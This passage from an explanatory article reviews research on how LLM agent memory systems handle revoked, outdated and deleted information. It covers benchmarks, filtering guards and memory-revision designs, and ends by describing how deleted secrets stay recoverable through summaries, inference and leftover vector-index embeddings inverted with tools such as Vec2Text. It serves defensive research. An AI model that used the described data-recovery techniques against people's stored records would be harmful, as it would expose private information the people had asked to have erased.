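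Direct insertion also guarantees that the store contains two contradictory records. When the systems worked from plain text, agents took the unsafe action in 10 per cent of trials on Graphiti, 5 per cent on cognee and 3 per cent or less on mem0, but in 45 per cent on Zep. A statement in the text that one policy replaced the other may have helped the models choose correctly on some systems, even though the store had not marked the old policy as replaced.

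The researchers also gave agents simulated tools, such as file access and a command line, in four further scenarios. This is somewhat closer to real use because the agents had to carry out an action, not just select it. Without a defence, agents used a dangerous tool in 17.2 per cent of 360 runs. Removing revoked records before the agent read them reduced this to 2.2 per cent. A filter that blocked dangerous commands did not change the rate, because agents following the old policies took actions that the filter did not classify as dangerous.

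The problem could be worse in real products than in the main test, where each agent read the store once and wrote nothing. Suppose the pharmacy's assistant follows the old rule on Friday and saves a note that it used the leaflet to answer a question about drug interactions. Because the note is new, nothing would prompt the store to mark it as revoked, and a filter would leave it in place.

Shen and colleagues tested this on Graphiti by saving agents' unsafe decisions. When they stored each decision as an explicit record, a new agent on a related task took the unsafe action in 72 per cent of runs, even though a filter removed the revoked policy. By the third task the rate was 83 per cent. When they instead used Graphiti's usual process for new text, Graphiti stored only 43 of the 358 decisions and marked 21 of those as superseded. The unsafe-action rate on the next task was then 7.5 per cent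 with the filter on. An application that logs every decision in the agent's memory therefore runs a much larger risk than one that relies on Graphiti's usual process.

Asking a second agent to check the first doesn't solve the problem if both search the same memory. In one test, a reviewing agent was given its own question and did not see the first agent's proposal, but it still chose the unsafe action in 96 per cent of the runs where the first agent had chosen it. Filtering every agent's searches reduced the rate to zero. Filtering only the first agent's searches would have left the reviewer exposed to the revoked rule.

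### A guard between the agent and its memory

An application can apply the store-level filter only if the memory system records revocations and makes them visible to the application. Shen and colleagues therefore built a *guard*, a program that inspects search results before the agent reads them. It first withholds any record marked as revoked, then looks for pairs of records that seem to contradict each other and withholds the older record in each pair. The guard deletes nothing from the store, and it passes the withheld records to the application separately, with a reason for each.

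To find contradictions, the guard reduces each text to its set of content words $W$ and measures how much of the smaller set also appears in the larger one.

$$\text{containment}(x,y)=\frac{|W(x)\cap W(y)|}{\min(|W(x)|,|W(y)|)}$$

Two records conflict if this value is at least 0.45 and they also contain opposite words from a fixed list, give different quantities, or contain different numbers of negations.

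Suppose the store contains "customers may take the medicine with the supplement" and "customers must not take the medicine with the supplement". Without common words such as "may" and "with", both texts reduce to "customer", "take", "medicine" and "supplement". The containment is 1, and only the second text has a negation, so the guard withholds the older advice.

But "customers may take the medicine with food" shares three of its four content words with the new warning, a containment of 0.75. The negations also differ, so the guard would treat this as a contradiction too. If the advice about food is older, the guard withholds it even though it is still correct.

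To withhold the outdated record, the guard must know which of two contradictory records is older. An early version guessed this from the order of the search results, which reflects relevance, not age. On a system without dates, it kept the revoked policy and withheld the current one, which raised the unsafe-action rate from zero to 100 per cent. The current version keeps both records and reports the conflict if it can't tell which is older. It also stops withholding records for contradictions once it has removed 60 per cent of the results, on the assumption that so many conflicts probably mean the test is wrong.

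With direct insertion, the guard removed every revoked record and no current ones. This only confirms that the guard can read the same mark as the store-level filter, so indirect insertion is the more informative test.

| System, indirect insertion | Unsafe actions without the guard | Unsafe actions with the guard |
|---|---|---|
| mem0, two configurations | 5 and 24 of 810 | 0 and 0 of 810 |
| Zep | 364 of 810 | 315 of 810 |
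| Graphiti | 81 of 810 | 83 of 810 |
| cognee | 44 of 810 | 53 of 810 |

For mem0, the first column includes a store-level filter, which had no marks to act on. The guard eliminated unsafe actions on mem0, made almost no difference on Graphiti, and slightly increased unsafe actions on cognee. On Zep, it caught only 4 of 14 revoked records because Zep splits one policy into several facts and marks only some of them as invalid.

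The guard also withheld 22 of the 132 records (one in six) that the researchers counted as current across all configurations with indirect insertion. Some of these may have contained the old policy, because the researchers' method for recognising old policies in rewritten text missed some. Even so, a pharmacy should not let such a crude test silently remove medical advice. It could show both records to a pharmacist when the guard reports a contradiction, and withhold records automatically only where the store has an explicit mark.

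The guard's second stage catches a changed fact only if the new fact is among the search results. A later section covers changes that nobody has announced to the system.

### When the old answer is earlier in the conversation

A customer can also return on Friday to the conversation in which the assistant gave Monday's advice. Suppose the pharmacy has by then replaced the old rule in its system prompt with the new one. If the software sends the new system prompt with her next message, the old instruction is gone, but Monday's answer is still in the transcript as an example to the model of what it did under that instruction.

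Developers generally expect the system prompt to take precedence. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) describes a degree of consensus that it applies to the whole conversation and overrides conflicting messages. Operators also change it at short notice. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) documents several changes xAI made to the system prompt of its "Ask Grok" function within one week.

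There appears to be no published experiment from 2025 or 2026 that changes the system prompt partway through a conversation and measures whether the model keeps following the old one. The closest evidence comes from cases where users change their own instructions or where facts change within one long prompt.

*SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves et al., 2026) tested 11 models on simulated conversations of 50 turns. In some of these, the user replaced an instruction about the form or style of the replies every five or ten turns. Average accuracy returned to its starting level with each new instruction, so the models could switch, but it then often fell faster than it had after the first instruction. The pharmacy's assistant might likewise follow the new rule at first and less reliably later, although it may follow a rule in the system prompt more consistently than one in an earlier user message.

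A model's own earlier replies also influence what it writes next. *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (2026) found that agents imitate their previous responses as if they were examples to follow. *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026) found that models tend to keep to their earlier reasoning when they receive new instructions, even if part of that reasoning is obsolete. An answer given under the old rule could therefore affect later answers even if the model has read the new rule.

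Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Changes*, studied why models return an old value after reading its replacement. They repeatedly changed a value in one prompt and asked for the latest. Qwen 2.5 7B made almost no mistakes in equally long prompts without changes, but did worse as old values accumulated. In 331 of its 333 errors, it returned an old value of the item it was asked about. In a related test with conversations about preferences, the model still held the current value when it answered with an old one, because a simple classifier could identify the current value from the model's internal numbers.

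Guo and colleagues trace these errors to *attention*, the mechanism by which a model weights earlier parts of the text as it produces each word. In their simplified model, the chance of copying a value equals its share of attention. If the current value has a score $\Delta$ higher than each of $k$ old values, that share is

$$P(\text{current})=\frac{e^{\Delta}}{e^{\Delta}+k}.$$

With $\Delta=1$, the current value has a 73 per cent chance of being chosen against one old value, but only 35 per cent against five. Several old values can therefore together be more likely to be chosen than the current one, even though each is less likely on its own. If the assistant repeated Monday's advice five times in a long conversation, a single correction might be at the same disadvantage.

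Such errors are also hard for a customer to notice. *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026) tested 39 models and found that over 97 per cent of wrong answers contained no sign of uncertainty. It also found that early information interfered with later information more than the reverse. *Unable to Forget* (2025) found that models increasingly return values from much earlier in the text as updates accumulate. *Learning to Forget* (2026) reports that telling a model to ignore earlier values helps only marginally, much like the prompt instruction in the revocation study.

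Newer models handle simple changes much better. In the tests by Guo and colleagues, GPT-4o returned old values on 32 of 36 prompts with 256 old values each, while GPT-5 and a Gemini model answered all 36 correctly. Four reasoning models made the best decision in 88 to 95 of 96 planning problems with revised constraints. Their remaining replies were invalid, incomplete or missing, so none clearly followed an old constraint. A single reversed piece of advice is probably more like these problems than like the hardest tests, in which the models had to work out the current state from a log of 2,048 operations. On those tests, GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 questions correctly and Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18.

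Both models answered all 40 questions correctly when given a summary of the current state instead of the log. For the pharmacy, this favours starting a new conversation with the current rules and the customer's details after an important change, or removing Monday's answer from the transcript that the software sends to the model. Either option loses some context and the discount for reusing a cached prefix, but the model no longer has to choose between the two answers.

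If the software keeps the transcript, a correction should give the new advice without repeating the old. When Guo and colleagues moved a reminder of an old value closer to the question, the rate at which Qwen 2.5 7B returned old values rose from 15 to 37 per cent, even though the reminder described the value as no longer current. GPT-4o returned no old values with the reminder in either position.

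## Can a system notice by itself that a stored fact is no longer true?

A memory system can filter out an outdated fact only after somebody or something has marked it as outdated. Often nobody reports the change, and the software has to infer it from, for example, a customer's passing remark.

Some changes replace a stored fact explicitly. If the assistant's memory contains "lives in Paris" and the customer writes "I moved to Lyon", both statements concern her home and only one can be current. Other changes are implied. Suppose the memory contains a marathon training plan, and she writes, "I tore a ligament yesterday, what helps with the swelling?" Her message doesn't mention the marathon and shares few words with the plan, but her injury means she should no longer do the 30-kilometre run scheduled for Sunday.

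To handle the injury, the system has to detect that her condition has changed, identify the stored items that the change affects, and take her new condition into account in later answers. A system that only detects the change might save a correct note about the ligament and still suggest the run when she asks what to do at the weekend.

### Explicit changes

A model that can read the whole history has little trouble with explicit changes. *Supersede* (Patel, 2026) tested leading models on simple generated conversations with statements such as "I'm in Atlanta now", and the models gave the current value every time.

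Memory systems do much worse, because they first have to extract the facts, update them and find them again. *Ground Truth First* (2026) cites scores of 18 per cent for mem0 and 7 per cent for Zep on questions about single updated facts in MemoryAgentBench, a public benchmark. *Harness the Memory* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 memory designs on several benchmarks, including MemoryAgentBench's questions about conflicting facts. The best design scored 0.32 to 0.55 out of 1, depending on which of three open-weight models answered the questions. The models were probably part of the problem, since they scored only 0.27 to 0.45 when given the full history.

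### How STALE tests implied changes

*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of implied changes. A change counts as implied if a new message, together with general knowledge, rules out a belief about the user drawn from an earlier message, and no message since that earlier one has explicitly denied, corrected or retired the belief.

In some cases the earlier and later messages concern the same attribute. For example, a user who gave Seattle as their home later talks about arranging the utilities at their new Portland apartment. In the others, a change in one attribute affects another, as when a user who said they cycle to work later mentions breaking a leg.

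To build each case, a language model invented a person and a message that supports some belief about them. It then wrote a later message that undermines the belief without mentioning it. A model acting as judge rejected pairs that were implausible, too obvious or not really in conflict, and human experts reviewed and edited the rest. The researchers expanded both messages into conversations and placed them among unrelated ones, up to 150,000 tokens in total. Each of the 400 cases has three questions:

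- A direct question asks about the old belief, such as "does the user still commute by cycling?"
- A false-premise question takes the old belief for granted, such as "Since the user rides a bike every day, can you create a maintenance plan?"
- An ordinary request mentions neither message, such as "Can you suggest a commute plan for this week?"

The table gives the percentage of acceptable answers for some of the 14 systems tested. In each pair, the first figure is for changes to the same attribute and the second is for changes that affect a different attribute.

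| System | Direct question | False premise | Ordinary request | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92 / 69 | 30 / 14 | 71 / 55 | 55.2 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 76 / 42 | 4 / 3.5 | 39 / 23 | 31.3 |
| LightMem | 52.5 / 21.5 | 1 / 0.5 | 23.5 / 7.5 | 17.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 35 / 9 | 2 / 2 | 29 / 17 | 15.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 30 / 9.5 | 0 / 0 | 11 / 1.5 | 8.7 |
| mem0 | 17 / 3.5 | 1 / 0 | 22 / 6.5 | 8.3 |
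| Zep | 10 / 3 | 0 / 1 | 19 / 3 | 6.0 |

LightMem, mem0 and Zep are memory systems, all run with GPT-4o mini. The other rows show models that read the history directly. Half of the 14 systems scored below 9 per cent overall. All the models date from March 2026 or earlier, so newer ones may well do better.

Questions with false premises were the hardest. When asked directly, Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised 92 per cent of the same-attribute changes, but it corrected only 30 per cent of the questions that assumed the old state. At the pharmacy, such a question might be "Since I can take both, should I take them at breakfast?" The scores may exaggerate the problem somewhat, because the question is the newest message and a model could reasonably take "rides a bike every day" to mean that the leg has healed. With medicines, though, the assistant should check before it accepts such a premise.

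Some of the benchmark's expected conclusions are also debatable. In one example, a user who has got used to life in Portland later finds a bark scorpion that dry heat has driven indoors and into a boot. The expected conclusion is that the user no longer lives in Portland, but the user could be on holiday, so a careful assistant would ask.

### Do revisions reach the memories they affect?

Chao and colleagues examined the errors of LightMem, the highest-scoring existing memory system. When LightMem saves new information, it compares it with the closest stored entries. In 60.5 per cent of cases, the three closest entries included the one that had just become outdated, but LightMem flagged only 3.3 per cent of those outdated entries for an update, so it caught roughly one outdated memory in fifty overall.

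For direct questions, LightMem's search found the new information in 77.5 per cent of cases, but it ranked the outdated memory first 88 per cent of the time and the new one first 5 per cent of the time. Even when the search found the new information, the answer was wrong for 56 per cent of direct questions, 79 per cent of ordinary requests and 99 per cent of false-premise questions. Better search would therefore help only a little, because the model also has to identify which memory is current.

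A model that reads the full history doesn't seem to work out which facts are outdated before a question arrives, either. Two Qwen models attended little to the earlier conversation while processing the later one that undermined it, which suggests that they did not reconcile the two in advance. The models tended to attend more to the newer conversation when they answered ordinary requests correctly, but this is only a correlation, from at most 20 cases in each group.

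### Can an assistant keep its own notes current?

In tests by Guo and colleagues, two recent models answered every question correctly from a summary of the current state. An assistant with long-term memory has to write that summary itself, and Patel measured how well it does so. The assistant read one conversation at a time and rewrote its notes after each. The notes could hold only 300 characters, about 50 words, and the assistant had to answer from them without seeing the conversations again.

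The test used 78 questions about facts that changed during chats in LongMemEval, a public benchmark.

| Model | Full history | Notes only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 77% |
| GPT-4.1 | 91% | 64% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 82% | 63% |

In some of the mistakes, the information was missing from the notes rather than outdated. When asked where a person called Rachel had moved, GPT-5.4 replied that it had no information about her. Patel's comparison covers only facts that changed, so it doesn't show how much of the difficulty comes from updating a fact and how much from fitting anything into 50 words.

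Longer notes may not do much to keep stored facts current. With GPT-4.1 mini, accuracy on a subset of 25 questions fell from 68 to 28 per cent when the history grew from about two conversations to about 48. Allowing 24 times as much text in the notes left accuracy at 28 per cent, with four correct answers gained and four lost. However, 25 questions are too few to rule out a moderate benefit.

Patel also trained a small model, Qwen 2.5 3B, on generated conversations in which a fact changed and later chat buried the update. The model earned a reward when its final answer gave the current value. On the 78 real questions, training raised the number of correct answers from 7 to 13 (9.0 to 16.7 per cent), though with only one training run, the gain could partly be luck. The reward also didn't distinguish outdated answers from missing ones, so the model may simply have learned to retain more facts.

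### Letting a model decide which memories stay active

The most flexible remedy is to have a language model decide what to do with old memories whenever new information arrives. mem0 already works roughly this way. According to *Fortunate Recall* (2026), mem0 finds similar memories and lets a model overwrite one, delete one or add the new fact without linking it to them. If the memory already contains an earlier home and the model adds "lives in Lyon", the memory then contains two homes.

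CUPMem, a prototype that Chao and colleagues built, files memories under fixed topics, such as health or daily routine. When a new conversation changes one topic, CUPMem also searches topics that the change might affect, plus a limited number of other memories. If a customer mentions that she is pregnant, for example, it could review the notes about her medicines as well as those about her health. A model then labels each retrieved memory as still valid, outdated, replaced or unknown. The "unknown" label lets the system stop relying on an old note before it has a replacement.

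CUPMem scored 68 per cent on STALE with GPT-4o mini, while the model alone scored 8.7 per cent. The largest gain was on questions with false premises, where CUPMem gave acceptable answers to 78 per cent of those about the same attribute and 75 per cent of those about a different one. CUPMem reads the labels before it answers, so it can reject a premise that matches an outdated memory.

CUPMem was much weaker on ordinary requests, scoring 32 and 43 per cent, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 71 and 55 per cent without any memory system. CUPMem can apparently label the cycling habit as outdated and still produce a poor commuting plan. The benchmark also contains only cases where something changed, so it does not measure how often CUPMem discards a memory that is still true. For a pharmacy, losing the note about a customer's penicillin allergy would be worse than keeping an old address.

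### Counting contradictions

TEPA, a system described by Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *TEPA*, revokes memories by counting evidence. Each memory has a key, which identifies its subject, and a value. The key might be "program for opening this type of file" and the value "program A". Each later result under the same key either supports the value or contradicts it. With $s$ supporting and $f$ contradicting results, TEPA estimates the chance that the memory is still valid as

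$$q=\frac{s+1}{s+f+2}.$$

It revokes the memory if $q$ falls below 0.3 after at least five results, or if the success rate among recent results falls below 0.34 once there are at least three. The rule about recent results matters for well-established memories. After ten supporting results, 25 contradictions are needed to bring $q$ below 0.3, since $11/37$ is about 0.297. If the recent window covers three results, two contradictions are enough to revoke the memory.

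TEPA works best when nobody states a change and it shows up only as failures. In a simulation, the researchers secretly changed which tool would work for a task. After the change, TEPA succeeded in 95 per cent of tasks, and most of its failures came in the first few attempts. A memory that kept everything active succeeded in 21 per cent, fewer than the 31 per cent with no memory. Tests with real files gave almost the same results. Both tests replaced the language model with fixed decision rules, so they show that the revocation rule works but not how a model would behave with it.

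The counting did not help when the change was explicit. On MemoryAgentBench's shorter set of single-fact updates, TEPA scored 89 per cent, the same as a simple store that keeps only the newest value for each key. In a test with changing user preferences, a version of TEPA that tries out new memories before relying on them did no better overall than a system with no memory.

TEPA cannot detect that the torn ligament makes the marathon plan outdated, because the injury and the plan have different keys. It also depends on the keys being correct. When the researchers corrupted 20 per cent of them, success after the change fell from 95 to 78 per cent. TEPA did worse than keeping everything on questions that link several facts, where it scored 4 per cent against 8 per cent, and on very long inputs, where it scored zero against 35 per cent. Counting would also be the wrong approach to Thursday's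 safety notice, since one notice from the regulator should outweigh any number of customers who reported no problem.

### Replacing facts by a fixed rule

Yadav's MemStrata system uses an exact rule to replace a fact as soon as a new statement contradicts it (*Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory*, 2026). It turns each statement into a subject, a relation and an object, such as "the customer's home", "is in" and "Paris". If a new statement has the same subject and relation but a different object, MemStrata ends the old fact's period of validity.

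```
old = memory.find_active(subject, relation)
if old and old.object != new_object:
    old.valid_to = now
if old is None or old.object != new_object:
    memory.insert(subject, relation, new_object, valid_from=now)
```

The rule does not use embedding similarity, which is as unreliable here as it is for matching questions in a cache. In a sample of 98 labelled pairs, contradictions had an average cosine similarity of 0.81 to the original statement, and restatements had 0.80.

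MemStrata correctly answered 95 to 100 per cent of questions on four sets of changed software facts, such as settings and version numbers. Ordinary retrieval got 20 to 43 per cent right, partly because the model often did not choose between the old and new values. When the model had to answer, it gave the old value for 15 to 40 per cent of questions with ordinary retrieval, compared with at most 3 per cent with MemStrata.

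Yadav also tested versions in which a language model judged whether a new statement contradicted a similar old one. These versions answered 35 to 70 per cent of questions correctly and gave the old value for 25 to 60 per cent. This is the most direct comparison between a fixed rule and a model's judgement, but the conditions favoured the rule because the old and new sentences differed in only one value and the experiments used small local models. Yadav also did not compare these methods with a store that simply sorted similar facts by order of arrival, which would have identified the current value in every case.

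The rule uses no model, but it depends on a model to extract the subject and relation, and two statements match only if the model phrases these the same way each time. Matching worked for about 97 per cent of the changes in one set of uniform sentences, but for only 44 per cent in free prose. In the free-prose test, MemStrata scored 62 per cent and retrieval with model reranking scored 74 per cent. Yadav reported this test in an appendix and excluded it from the main results.

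The pharmacy's leaflets and notices are free prose. The model might extract "the medicine with the supplement", "is" and "safe" from Monday's advice, and "the supplement", "weakens" and "the medicine" from the notice. The subjects and relations differ, so the rule would leave both facts active. For the same reason, it would leave the marathon plan in place despite the torn ligament.

A fixed rule can also replace facts that are still true. If the memory contains "the customer takes iron tablets" and the customer mentions taking vitamin D, the subject and relation match, so the rule would replace the first fact even though she may well take both. MemStrata prompts its extraction model to extract only statements that contain a single replaceable value, so avoiding this error depends on the model identifying those statements correctly.

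### What two time records add

Like Zep, MemStrata can keep separate dates for when a fact was true and when the system learned it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends this for agents that run for weeks or months, face audits or depend on past states. According to the guide, favoring recent memories is enough for short-lived agents, because keeping both dates takes more storage and makes searches more complex.

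With two records, a system can also distinguish a stored fact that has changed, such as the customer's home, from one that was never true. Monday's advice was probably never right, so it would have no period of validity, even though the system relied on it until Thursday.

As with dated documents, a wrong date can lead a system to prefer the old fact. In its tests, MemStrata treated the order of arrival as the order of events, so an old leaflet uploaded again would count as the newest. Showing the model the history can also lead to wrong answers. In *Ground Truth First*, the model answered 72 of 81 questions correctly with a store that kept two time records, and 79 with one that kept the history in ordinary prose. The score was lower with the dated store because it also returned outdated values.

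### Facts that expire with time

A system can identify some outdated facts by checking the date, without any new evidence. For example, "You're going to Singapore in July" is wrong by August. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a background process in ChatGPT that rewrites such a memory as "You went to Singapore in July 2026". Under the older system, ChatGPT might recommend takeaway food in Singapore to a user who had already returned home.

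Patel cites OpenAI's own figures for this ability, which rose from 9.4 per cent in 2024 to 75.1 per cent in 2026. According to OpenAI, the test measures whether ChatGPT responds correctly to prompts whose right answer changes over time. The 2024 system relied on saved memories, mostly notes the user had explicitly asked for, while the 2026 system uses the new background process. OpenAI has not released the questions or the method, so nobody outside the company can check the results.

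Even if the reported figures are accurate, the 2026 system failed a quarter of the prompts. The figures also do not show how often ChatGPT would recognize that a torn ligament affects a marathon plan. To do so, it would have to match the injury with memories that never mention it, as in STALE, whereas the stored text about a trip often includes an end date.

The user usually knows when a fact has changed, so she can correct the memory if she can see it. Engadget's *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier* reports that ChatGPT now writes a summary of what it remembers, which users can read and update. They can also see which stored information shaped an answer, and edit or delete it. Few customers would regularly read such a summary for a pharmacy's assistant. It would be more practical for the assistant to ask "Are you still taking the supplement?" before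 it relies on an old note.

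## What can still be recovered after a stored item is deleted?

A customer who finds an old note in the assistant's memory may want it gone, not corrected. Suppose she told the pharmacy's assistant in January that she takes the medicine, and now asks it to forget this. The software deletes her message and confirms the deletion, but the fact may survive in other forms:

- The assistant may have copied it into a summary or a customer profile before the deletion.
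- Other messages may imply it. If she asked about the medicine's side effects and ordered a refill every month, she probably takes it, even if no remaining message says so.
- The text or its embedding may remain in a database file, a search index or a backup, where the application no longer looks.

After an item is deleted, an ordinary question to the assistant can still reveal a summary of it or an implied fact. Traces in files matter mainly if somebody gets access to the storage.

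### Summaries that outlive the message

An agent that resets after every task has no summaries to clean up. For agents that run for months, Ding and colleagues list five properties that the system should preserve, one of which is that deleting an item extends to the items derived from it.

*AfterDeleteBench* (Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a deletion does not spread. Each test had two versions. In one, the agent received a message containing an invented secret, the software summarised the agent's memory, and the researchers then deleted the message. In the other, a control agent went through the same steps with a neutral message, so it could produce the secret only by guessing or from some other source.

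The researchers then asked each agent directly for the secret. With Qwen 2.5 7B, one question recovered 68 per cent of 200 secrets and 64 per cent of another 200 with unfamiliar types and wording. The controls never produced a secret. Agents that stored only separate messages, with no summary, also revealed nothing after the deletion.

The software in this test made its summaries by joining the stored messages word for word, so the secret was always in the summary. The experiment therefore mainly shows that the model will repeat the secret when asked. A summary written by a model may leave the secret out. Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026), in *Forget the Lineage*, planted 35 secrets in conversations and had a model with 1.5 billion parameters write the memories. This model copied the exact secret into a derived memory in 14 of the 35 cases, which is still far too often for an operator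 to assume that deleting the message is enough.

A secret can also be recovered from parts stored separately. Saleh and colleagues used codes made of a region, a memorable word and a number, such as "NORTH-FALCON-4827". They stored the three parts in different records, together with a rule for joining them, so a search of memory for the complete code would have found nothing. Three models still reconstructed it in 62 to 99 per cent of cases.

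When the researchers left out the number, no model recovered a complete code, but the models still gave the region and the word in at least 66 per cent of cases. If the pharmacy checks only whether the assistant can repeat a customer's full address, it could fail to notice that the assistant still reveals her street.

Removing everything derived from the deleted message reduced recovery to zero in every setting where it had previously succeeded. The software either deleted each affected summary or rebuilt it from the remaining messages. It could do this because the benchmark kept complete *provenance*, a record of which items the system had made from which others. Many real systems don't keep such a record, and a customer profile may draw on dozens of conversations. The next section covers methods for finding derived items, including LinEra, a system proposed by Ameur and colleagues.

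The kind of secret used also made removal easier. A random code has one correct spelling and exists only in the messages that the researchers planted. A fact such as "she takes the medicine" is harder to remove because it can be worded in many ways, and a model can infer it from messages that the system never linked to the deleted one.

### Facts that other messages imply

In *MEMCUT*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) measured how often a deleted fact can still be deduced. They designed 456 secrets and hid them in 15 conversations about work, family and friends, each covering one to three months. For each secret, they wrote a *disclosure* that states it and about eight *evidence* messages that support it without stating it.

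In one case, a user asks the assistant to forget that their company hired a firm owned by the wife of its chief financial officer (CFO). Even without the disclosure, the fact follows from four links: the company hired the firm, a certain woman owns the firm, she is married to a certain man, and he is the CFO. Two messages support each link, so $2^4=16$ different combinations of messages reveal the fact.

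Deleting one message from each link removes half of the evidence, but the fact can still be deduced. However, deleting both messages about the marriage breaks all 16 combinations. The *minimal cut* is the smallest set of evidence messages whose removal breaks every combination, which here is two messages. Across all the secrets, the minimal cut averaged three messages and never exceeded five.

Zhang and colleagues measured the result of a deletion in two ways. *Native recovery* is the share of secrets that a model gets right when the memory system searches for relevant items as usual. *Residual recovery* is the share it gets right when the researchers give it every surviving item that came from the disclosure or the evidence. When native recovery is low but residual recovery is high, the system seems to have deleted the secrets, but the model can still recover many of them from the items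 left in memory.

They tested five memory designs with four models, starting each deletion from a fresh copy of the memory. One method deleted only the disclosure and everything derived from it. Another also searched the memory with the user's deletion request, took the 20 closest messages and had a model choose 10 of them to delete. The table gives the percentage of secrets recovered, as a range over the four models.

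| Memory design | Native, disclosure deleted | Residual, disclosure deleted | Native, ten more deleted | Residual, ten more deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single messages | 57–60 | 96–99 | 8–11 | 41–46 |
| Whole sessions | 17–29 | 97–99 | 4–11 | 54–64 |
| MemoryBank (messages and daily summaries) | 40–44 | 93–99 | 13–17 | 72–76 |
| Nemori (rewritten narratives) | 53–65 | 85–94 | 25–33 | 52–57 |
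| LightMem (summaries without the original text) | 63–77 | 89–94 | 20–23 | 39–43 |

After the item disclosing a secret was deleted, recovery was still 85 to 99 per cent. Deleting ten more items, more than enough for any minimal cut, still left recovery at 39 to 76 per cent. The store of single messages contains no summaries and still supported over 40 per cent of the secrets, so summaries are not the main reason.

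With the store of single messages, the assistant's answers were also a misleading guide to what remained in memory. After the ten further deletions, the assistant revealed only about one in five of the secrets that its memory still held evidence for. The deletion request and a later question search the memory in similar ways, so the assistant often fails to find the evidence that the cleanup missed. A better search engine, or a question in different words, might still find it.

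Finding the evidence was harder than deciding what to delete. The 20 candidates contained only about half of the evidence, because many messages that resembled the request had nothing to do with the secret. In the CFO case, the 20 candidates included two evidence messages from different links, and deleting both broke neither link. With 30 candidates, the model also saw the second message about hiring the firm but kept it. With 50, it deleted both messages about the marriage, and the secret could no longer be deduced.

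On a subset of 144 secrets, raising the number of candidates from 20 to 60 while still deleting ten lowered residual recovery by 12 to 24 percentage points. Deleting all 20 original candidates instead of ten lowered it by at most 6.5 points. The pharmacy should therefore widen its search before increasing the number of deletions. For example, it could also search separately for each person and product in the request.

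Cleanup of this kind also deletes harmless messages, which at a pharmacy could include a note about an allergy. On average, 4.5 of the 20 candidates in the store of single messages were evidence messages, so at least five of the ten deletions must have removed other messages.

The percentages apply to secrets with about eight deliberately planted clues, and real conversations may contain fewer. The test of residual recovery is also easier than a real attack, because the model received the relevant items without thousands of unrelated ones and chose from four answers, including the secret. Someone who stole the memory without knowing what to look for would probably find less. Guessing doesn't explain the results, though, because a control model recovered nothing once the researchers removed both the disclosure and all the evidence.

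### Embeddings that stay in the index

A deleted item can also remain in the files behind a search index. Many vector databases arrange embeddings in an HNSW (hierarchical navigable small world) graph, which links each embedding to some of its neighbours. A search follows these links towards the embedding of the question. Removing an embedding would break some of the paths, so databases often only mark it as deleted and leave it out of the results.

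Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost Vectors*, stored 5,000 Wikipedia passages in the ChromaDB database and deleted 500 with the normal command. The database returned nothing for the deleted passages, but the researchers could still read all 500 embeddings, practically unchanged, from its index file. In FAISS, a widely used search library, the index type they tested has no delete function.

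They also count a third database, Weaviate, as affected, but the evidence is indirect. Its files grew from 52.5 to 55.4 megabytes after the deletion, and the researchers' tool could not read the embeddings in them. The growth is consistent with the embeddings still being there but doesn't prove that they are.

An attacker who has the embeddings must still turn them back into text. The program Vec2Text does this by guessing a text, embedding it, comparing the result with the stolen embedding and revising the guess. In tests on 98 Wikipedia biographies of living people, it recovered 26 per cent of personal names and 46 per cent of places. From 1,000 invented clinical records, it recovered half of the patients' surnames, 28 per cent of the diagnoses and 3 per cent of the drugs, but no dates of birth.

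These names were not lucky guesses. When the researchers gave Vec2Text 200 lists of random numbers, none of the many names it produced was the surname of a patient in the records.

The reconstructed texts as a whole were poor. The researchers scored them from 0 to 1 by the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, and Wikipedia passages scored 0.21. They compare this with a score of zero for secure deletion, which makes 0.21 look better than it is. In another of their tests, text reconstructed from embeddings with so much added noise that they no longer resembled the originals still scored about 0.07, because fluent text shares some words with almost any other text.

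Real notes from intensive care scored below 0.01. Further training on medical texts raised the score to 0.08, and a more thorough search for the best wording raised it to 0.23, though the 0.23 covers only the records the researchers retained. The danger from a stolen index may therefore grow as these programs improve, even if the stolen data stays the same.

Chakraborttii and colleagues also claim that an attacker doesn't need to know which embedding model the victim used. However, they only tested whether the finished reconstructions were similar to the originals when measured with other embedding models. They did not try to reconstruct text from those models' embeddings. Vec2Text scored 0.02 when they tried it on OpenAI embeddings, which suggests that the choice of model matters a great deal.

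Embeddings marked as deleted can still be removed from the index. According to *Removing items from k-NN index*, a discussion on the forum of the search software OpenSearch, background merges clean up deleted documents, and an operator can also start a merge manually. Rebuilding the index from the remaining items should have the same effect. Either way, a backup or stolen copy made before the cleanup stays just as readable.

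### When a deletion makes another copy

A program can also create a copy of the text when it deletes it. Ameur and colleagues read the code of mem0 2.2.1, the newest version in Mem0's release notes, and found that deleting a memory writes its old text to a history table. The table is in an unencrypted database separate from the memories, so clearing the vector store would leave a readable copy behind.

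Mem0 appears to keep this history deliberately. The documentation for its hosted service describes history entries that can record a deletion and have a field for the memory's previous text. Like soft revocation, the history helps with audits and mistaken changes, but if a customer asks the pharmacy to erase her data, the staff have to clear the history too.

Deleted text can also be recovered from ordinary databases, because deleting a row often just marks its space as free and leaves the text in the file until new data overwrites it. In tests with memories written by a model with 7 billion parameters, an attacker with access to every file, including backups, recovered 70 of 71 secrets after ordinary deletion. That figure includes secrets in derived memories, so it doesn't show how many could be recovered from leftover rows and backups alone.

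Deleting one memory can also bring back an older one. Since version 2.0, mem0 no longer overwrites a memory when a fact changes. It adds the new memory and links it to the ones it replaces. Mem0's *SDK & Tools* (2026) describes an option, off by default, that deletes these older memories along with the newer one so they don't resurface. Suppose the assistant saved "takes the medicine and the supplement" on Monday and "stopped the supplement" on Thursday. If the customer deletes Thursday's note with the default setting, the assistant may use Monday's again.

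### How to test whether a deletion worked

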